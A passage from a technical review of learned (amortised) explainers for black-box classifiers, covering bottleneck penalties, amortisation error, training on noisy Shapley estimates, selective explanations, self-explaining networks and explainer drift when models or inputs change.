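A bottleneck penalty acts on the explainer's mask, so it can be combined with any of these remedies. Paranjape and colleagues' divergence penalty penalizes each visible feature and gives a bonus for uncertain selections. Adding it to REAL-X would be a small change, because REAL-X already penalizes each visible feature and only the bonus would be new. With a reference probability of 0.1 and β = 0.05, the per-feature term is 0.11 nats, close to the λ of 0.1 that REAL-X used on one of the artificial datasets.

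Hide&Seek is even closer to the method of Schulz and colleagues, who used the same mixing formula to add Gaussian noise to a classifier's activations. Hide&Seek applies the formula to the input and mixes in real values instead of noise. For roughly Gaussian features, Schulz and colleagues' information penalty could replace the average mask value. The penalty for a standard Gaussian feature would then average 0.44 nats at a mask value of 0.5 and 2.2 nats at 0.9. It would grow without limit as the mask value approached 1, so the explainer could never show a feature completely.

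The published versions of REAL-X and Hide&Seek have no such penalty, and a strong one could undo part of what they achieve. In the example with three coin tosses, REAL-X drops the switch if the penalty exceeds 0.12 per feature. Compression would have to stay weak enough that the benefit of selecting a switch feature outweighs the penalty.

Singh and colleagues tested LAX, an explainer whose entropy penalty is loosely based on the bottleneck principle, with a frozen classifier. All of LAX's scores come from running the classifier on partly hidden images. These scores could also rise if a mask's outline influenced the classifier's predictions, so they can't show whether LAX encodes the answer.

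TimeX++ combines a frozen classifier with a divergence penalty and generated filler, but its generator receives the original series as well as the mask, so it could carry hidden values into the new series. Schulz and colleagues' readout bottleneck comes closest to combining all the protections, with its frozen classifier, realistic noise and information penalty, but their tests didn't measure encoding. A direct test would train a black-box model on data with a known switch feature, fit each explainer at several values of β, and count how often the switch stays visible.

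## When does a single forward pass give a wrong explanation?

An explainer with a sound training objective can still explain a particular input wrongly, because one network produces the explanations for every input. The risk is greatest when the explainer is too small, when its training data included few similar inputs, or when the black-box model has changed since training. These errors are easy to miss because the average loss can stay low. If the explainer approximates a reference score such as Shapley values, a sampling method can find and correct some of them. A bottleneck explainer such as VIBI has no reference score, so it needs a different test.

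### Amortisation error and its sources

Let ℓ(x, e) be the loss of explanation e for input x. The amortisation error is the gap between the loss of the explainer's output, e_θ(x), and the lowest loss that any explanation of x could reach:

$$A(x) = \ell(x, e_\theta(x)) - \min_e \ell(x, e).$$

For an explainer that imitates a reference score, ℓ is the squared distance from that score and its minimum is zero, so A(x) equals that squared distance. For VIBI, ℓ is the prediction loss plus the weighted penalty. In both cases A(x) measures only how well the explainer meets its own objective, so an explainer that has found a perfect code for the answer may have no amortisation error.

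*Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) identifies two sources of error in a learned Shapley explainer: the limited range of functions its network can express and the limited amount of training data. A network that is too small has high error even on its training inputs, while one trained on too little data may fit those inputs but fail on new ones.

Explanations can also be wrong because the training targets are noisy, as when an explainer learns to imitate a sampling method that uses few queries and so has large sampling errors. Explanations of rare inputs can be wrong because those inputs contribute little to the average training loss. Finally, if the developers update the black-box model, the explainer still describes the old one.

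### How a good average hides a bad explanation

Suppose an explainer scores each word by how much it pushes a classifier towards "positive". It has learned that "amazing" is a positive word, but not what "not" does to it. These are invented scores for one review:

| | The | acting | was | not | amazing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Explainer's score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |

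The mean squared error for this review is (0.25 + 0.36)/5 = 0.122. If one review in a hundred is like this and the error on each of the others is 0.005, the average error is 0.0062. A second explainer that handles "not" correctly but has an error of 0.007 on every review has a higher average error. Choosing by average error would therefore favour the explainer that misses the most important word in every review of this kind.

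Differences in scale can hide far more errors. *Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) trained networks to predict Banzhaf values, which resemble Shapley values but weight all subsets of features equally. Most images had very small scores and a few had large ones. For example, nine images might each have scores with a squared length of 0.01, and a tenth might have scores with a squared length of 1. An explainer that outputs zeros for the nine and has a squared error of 0.01 on the tenth has a total squared error about 91% lower than one that outputs zeros for all ten, yet it gives no information about which features matter in nine of the images.

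Similarly, the real explainer had a lower squared error than the noisy targets it had learned from, but it ranked the features of each image less accurately. Rescaling every target to the same length fixed the ranking but raised the squared error. This problem is smaller for Shapley values because they always add up to the difference between the model's output with all features and its output with none, which keeps their scale more consistent.

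### Why noisy targets can work

Exact Shapley values take too long to compute for thousands of training images, so Covert and colleagues trained on rough estimates. If ã(x) is a noisy estimate of the reference score, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\|e_\theta(x) - \tilde{a}(x)\|^2 = \|e_\theta(x) - \mathbb{E}[\tilde{a}(x)]\|^2 + N(x),$$

where N(x) is the variance of the estimate. The explainer can't change N(x), so the best it can do is predict the average estimate. Suppose a patch has a true score of 0.4 and the estimates are 0.1 or 0.7 with equal probability. Predicting 0.4 gives an expected loss of 0.09, while predicting 0.1 gives 0.18. The best prediction is the true score, although no estimate ever equals it.

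If the estimates of a feature's importance are 0.2 or 0.8, the best prediction is 0.5, and more data will only bring the explainer's output closer to that wrong value. Variance has a milder effect. For a linear explainer, Covert and colleagues prove a bound in which noisier estimates require more training steps to reach the same accuracy.

In practice each training image had only one noisy estimate, and a network that memorised the estimates would reproduce their noise. To avoid this, the network has to average the noise out across similar images. Covert and colleagues tried to stop before memorisation set in by keeping the version of the network that did best on separate validation images. They also started their explainer from the weights of the classifier it explained, which probably helped it treat similar images alike.

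The experiment used a vision transformer and the 9,469 training images of Imagenette, each divided into 196 patches. The training targets came from KernelSHAP with as few as 512 queries per image, and the reference values came from KernelSHAP with a million queries on 100 images. The explainer trained on the 512-query targets was about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 20,000 queries, roughly 40 times as many. Training for 50 epochs adds the equivalent of 183 queries per image, which reduces the ratio to about 29. With equal computation, the explainer beat separate KernelSHAP runs on datasets as small as 250 images.

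SGD-Shapley often had the lowest squared error of the three estimators tested, but because it is biased, the explainer trained on its estimates was less accurate than the estimates themselves. So a user who chooses an estimator to train on by its accuracy on single inputs could choose the wrong one.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports trouble training FastSHAP on BERT, a language model. Memory limited each training step to one text with 32 masks, and training was unstable and took three days on one high-end graphics card. The paper attributes the trouble to the 32 masks, arguing that the explainer was in effect learning to imitate KernelSHAP with 32 queries, which is unreliable. But using 32 masks per step doesn't seem to limit accuracy, because noise in the individual masks can average out over training. Covert and colleagues also trained FastSHAP with 32 masks per step, and it did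 about as well as their own method. Processing a single text per step is a more likely cause of the instability.

### Predicting which explanations are wrong

An explainer that is accurate on average will still fail on some inputs. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) tries to identify those inputs and makes extra queries only for them.

1. Train an explainer on noisy Shapley estimates. The estimates add features in 12 random orders and average each feature's effect, which takes 12d + 1 model runs for d features.
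2. Build an uncertainty score. One version trains 20 explainers with different random seeds and measures how much they disagree. The other trains a small network to predict the squared distance between the explainer's output and a sampled explanation.
3. Choose the share of inputs that should get the fast explanation, and use separate calibration data to set the matching threshold on the uncertainty score.
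4. For a new input below the threshold, return the explainer's output.
5. For an input above it, run the sampling method too and return a mixture, λ times the explainer's output plus 1 − λ times the sampled explanation.

The calibration data also determine λ, separately for each range of uncertainty. If the two explanations have independent errors with mean squares a and m, and the sampling method is unbiased, the best weight is λ = m/(a + m) and the mixture's error is am/(a + m). With a = 0.3 and m = 0.1, λ is 0.25 and the error is 0.075, lower than either explanation alone. In the experiments, mixing reduced the average error even on the two datasets where replacing the explainer's output with the sampled explanation increased it.

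The four tasks were predicting income from 12 facts about a person (Adult), predicting whether a news article would be widely shared from 58 features (News), classifying Yelp reviews, and classifying possibly toxic texts (Toxigen). The black-box models were small networks for the tabular data and versions of BERT and RoBERTa for the texts. Each dataset had 4,000 examples, half of them for training. The table shows the mean squared distance from the reference Shapley values. The error in the less reliable half follows from the other two columns, and the last column is the rank correlation between predicted and actual error for the version with the small network.

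| Dataset | All inputs | More reliable half | Less reliable half | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.025 | 0.69 |
| News | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.039 | 0.23 |
| Yelp | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| Toxigen | 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.057 | 0.93 |

The prediction works very well on Toxigen and poorly on News. One possible reason is that the small network learns from the distance to a sampled explanation, which includes sampling noise. It may therefore flag inputs where the sampling method is unreliable, and extra sampling helps least on those inputs. The version with 20 explainers did better on News, with a correlation of 0.43, but it can miss mistakes that all 20 make because they share the same design.

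In a Yelp example from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, a customer writes that a pizza is better than most chain pizza but "not amazing on the cheese", and the classifier labels the review negative. The reference explanation marks "not amazing" as a reason, but the explainer highlights "Better than" instead. Mixing in the sampled explanation restores "not amazing" and cuts the error from 0.31 to 0.07.

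The original error of 0.31 is almost three times the Yelp average, but the average explanation wasn't good either. The explainer's scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.2 with the reference, and sending 20% of reviews to the sampling method raised it to just over 0.3. The text explainer is a linear function of each token's embedding and learned from 2,000 reviews with noisy targets, so it had at least three of the problems listed above. Monteiro Paes and colleagues report that the same extra sampling reduced the error of the worst 5% of Yelp explanations by only about 30%.

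The average number of model runs depends on how many inputs get the extra queries. For a 100-token review, the sampling method takes 1,201 runs, so using it on 20% of reviews averages 241 runs per explanation. The reference took 8,192 runs, or about 18 seconds per Yelp review on a high-end graphics card. On Toxigen, the selective method with an average of 1,000 runs was more accurate than pure sampling with about 6,000. That is a good reduction in compute, but the selective method loses much of the speed that makes a learned explainer attractive.

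### A test for bottleneck explainers

Both methods need a reference score that sampling can estimate without bias. Shapley values qualify because they are averages over subsets. VIBI's best mask doesn't qualify, because it is the solution to an optimisation problem and depends on an approximator that changes throughout training. There is no correct mask to sample, so there is no target for the explainer to match and no obvious distance to predict.

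The natural alternative is to freeze the trained approximator, optimise the same loss afresh for one input, and see how much lower it gets. For VIBI with k = 1 and hard selections, this doesn't even require a search. The best selection probabilities, p*, follow from the formula derived earlier, which needs only the approximator's prediction from each chunk alone. Substituting them into the loss gives

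$$A(x) = \beta\, D_{KL}(p(x)\,\|\,p^*(x)).$$

Computing the best probabilities, p*, takes one run of the approximator per chunk, so a digit split into 49 patches takes 49 runs. In the review "slow start, wonderful acting", the best probability for "wonderful" at β = 0.1 was 0.95. An explainer that gave 0.7 to "start" and 0.1 to each other word would have an amortisation error of 0.28 nats, more than the lowest achievable loss of 0.24. For larger k, p* has no simple formula, so the test needs a gradient search that starts from the explainer's output.

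The search could lower the loss without improving the explanation, either by exploiting errors in the approximator, as the per-image masks of Dabkowski and Gal did with the classifier, or by finding a better code. The test should therefore also run the black-box model on the input with each mask applied. If the new mask lowers the loss but does no better on the black-box model, the problem is the objective, not amortisation.

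Schulz and colleagues came close to this test with their per-sample and readout bottlenecks, but a clean comparison would change only the search.

Once the per-input errors are known, a user could adapt *Selective Explanations* to VIBI by training a small network to predict A(x) and running the search only where the prediction is high. Disagreement between several explainers would be a less reliable signal, because explainers trained with different approximators can learn different codes and would then disagree even on inputs where each has reached its lowest possible loss.

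### Models that explain themselves

A more radical option drops the separate black-box model. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) train a classifier that outputs a subset of the input features along with its prediction. The subset is meant to be sufficient, meaning the prediction stays the same when the other features change.

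The network first processes the full input, predicts a class, and gives each feature a score between 0 and 1. Features that score above 0.5 form the subset. The network then processes the input again with new values for all the other features. The loss is the sum of three terms: the usual classification loss, a loss for changing the predicted class on the second pass, and a penalty on the size of the subset.

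Training the explainer and the classifier together as one network removes two of the earlier difficulties. The explanation can't become outdated as the model changes, and masked inputs are no longer out-of-distribution because the classifier learns to handle them. But the subset of features still comes from a single forward pass, with no check that it works for the particular input. The method also can't explain an existing model, and training takes about twice as much computation as usual.

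The effect on accuracy varied. It rose by 0.15% on handwritten digits, fell by 1.96% on CIFAR-10 and fell by 4.7% on ImageNet. On two text tasks the loss was below 1%. On ImageNet, Bassan and colleagues compared the subsets with those of three methods that search separately for each image:

| Method | Share of image selected | Subsets that were sufficient | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
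| Self-explaining network | 0.46% | 80.9% | 0.0001 |
| SIS | 0.15% | 77.3% | 262 |
| Anchors | 20.3% | 88.9% | 119 |
| Gradient search | 79.0% | 90.9% | 267 |

The self-explaining network was far faster and its subsets were small, but about one in five of them failed the test. Anchors and gradient search failed less often, but their subsets were much larger. The test was mild in that an attack could shift each unselected pixel by at most 0.12, which left most of the image recognisable. A classifier that resists small changes could therefore pass with no pixels selected. The self-explaining network had also been trained against this attack, while the other methods explained ordinary classifiers.

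A stricter version on the digits replaced all unselected pixels with random values. The subsets then averaged 0.65% of the image, or about five pixels, and 99.1% were sufficient. The pixel values alone seem unlikely to explain this result, since five black-or-white pixels in fixed positions can form only 32 patterns. The same network chooses the pixels and classifies the masked image, so it could encode the digit in the positions it chooses. EVAL-X would therefore be a fairer test.

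With random replacement words, 95.7% of the film-review subsets were sufficient, but they contained 49.7% of the words. In another experiment, Bassan and colleagues found that the subset size settles at 50% when the size penalty is close to zero, because the explanation part then hardly changes from its random starting point. The film-review subsets may have arisen in a similar way, in which case the high score mainly shows that half a review is usually enough to classify it.

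### When the inputs or the model change

An explainer trained on one hospital's X-rays may do worse on another's, but few studies seem to have tested mask explainers on inputs that differ from their training data. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) compares fixed and adapted explainers, but its explainers describe a language model's internal features and don't select parts of the input.

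An explainer can stay accurate while the model it explains is changing, but only if its training keeps pace with the largest changes. The most direct evidence comes from *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, in which Beechey and Şimşek (2025) trained a Shapley explainer alongside an agent learning by trial and error to play a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states. With one or two explainer updates per agent update, the explainer's error spiked when the agent's play improved sharply. With 10 or 50, the error stayed fairly low throughout.

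Beechey and Şimşek also trained the approximator on game states recorded while the agent was still learning, then measured its error in explaining the final agent. The error was higher than when they trained it on states from the final agent's own games. They closed only part of the gap by giving more weight to recorded moves that the final agent would be likely to make. The game is tiny, so the size of these effects may not carry over to images or text.

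In *ExplainerPFN*, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) train one explainer on artificial tables and apply it to 11 real datasets, giving it only the inputs and the black-box model's predictions. Its correlation with the exact Shapley values of a random forest ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, with a median of 0.44. They acknowledge that the artificial tables may miss important properties of real ones. Part of the error is unavoidable because two models can make identical predictions for different reasons. For example, two classifiers can both label an image "polar bear", one by detecting the bear and the other by detecting the snow. Another pretrained network, given ten reference explanations from the model being explained, did better than ExplainerPFN on 7 of the 11 datasets.

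For many users, changes to the model will matter sooner than changes in the inputs. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which proposes a learned Shapley explainer for physics simulations, concedes that amortisation is worthwhile for few people outside industry, because most don't need enough explanations before the model changes. A learned uncertainty score may not reflect such a change. If the score depends only on the input, as it does for tabular data in *Selective Explanations*, updating the model won't change it.

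A safer approach is to draw 50 recent inputs at random, run the reference sampling method on the current model, and compare the results with the explainer's output. If 5% of the explanations are badly wrong, the sample will include at least one of them 92% of the time. With VIBI, a user can first check how often the approximator agrees with the current black-box model, which takes one query per input. If they agree less often than they did after training, the explainer is probably out of date. Continued agreement doesn't prove that the explainer is still accurate, because an updated model can give the same answers using different features.
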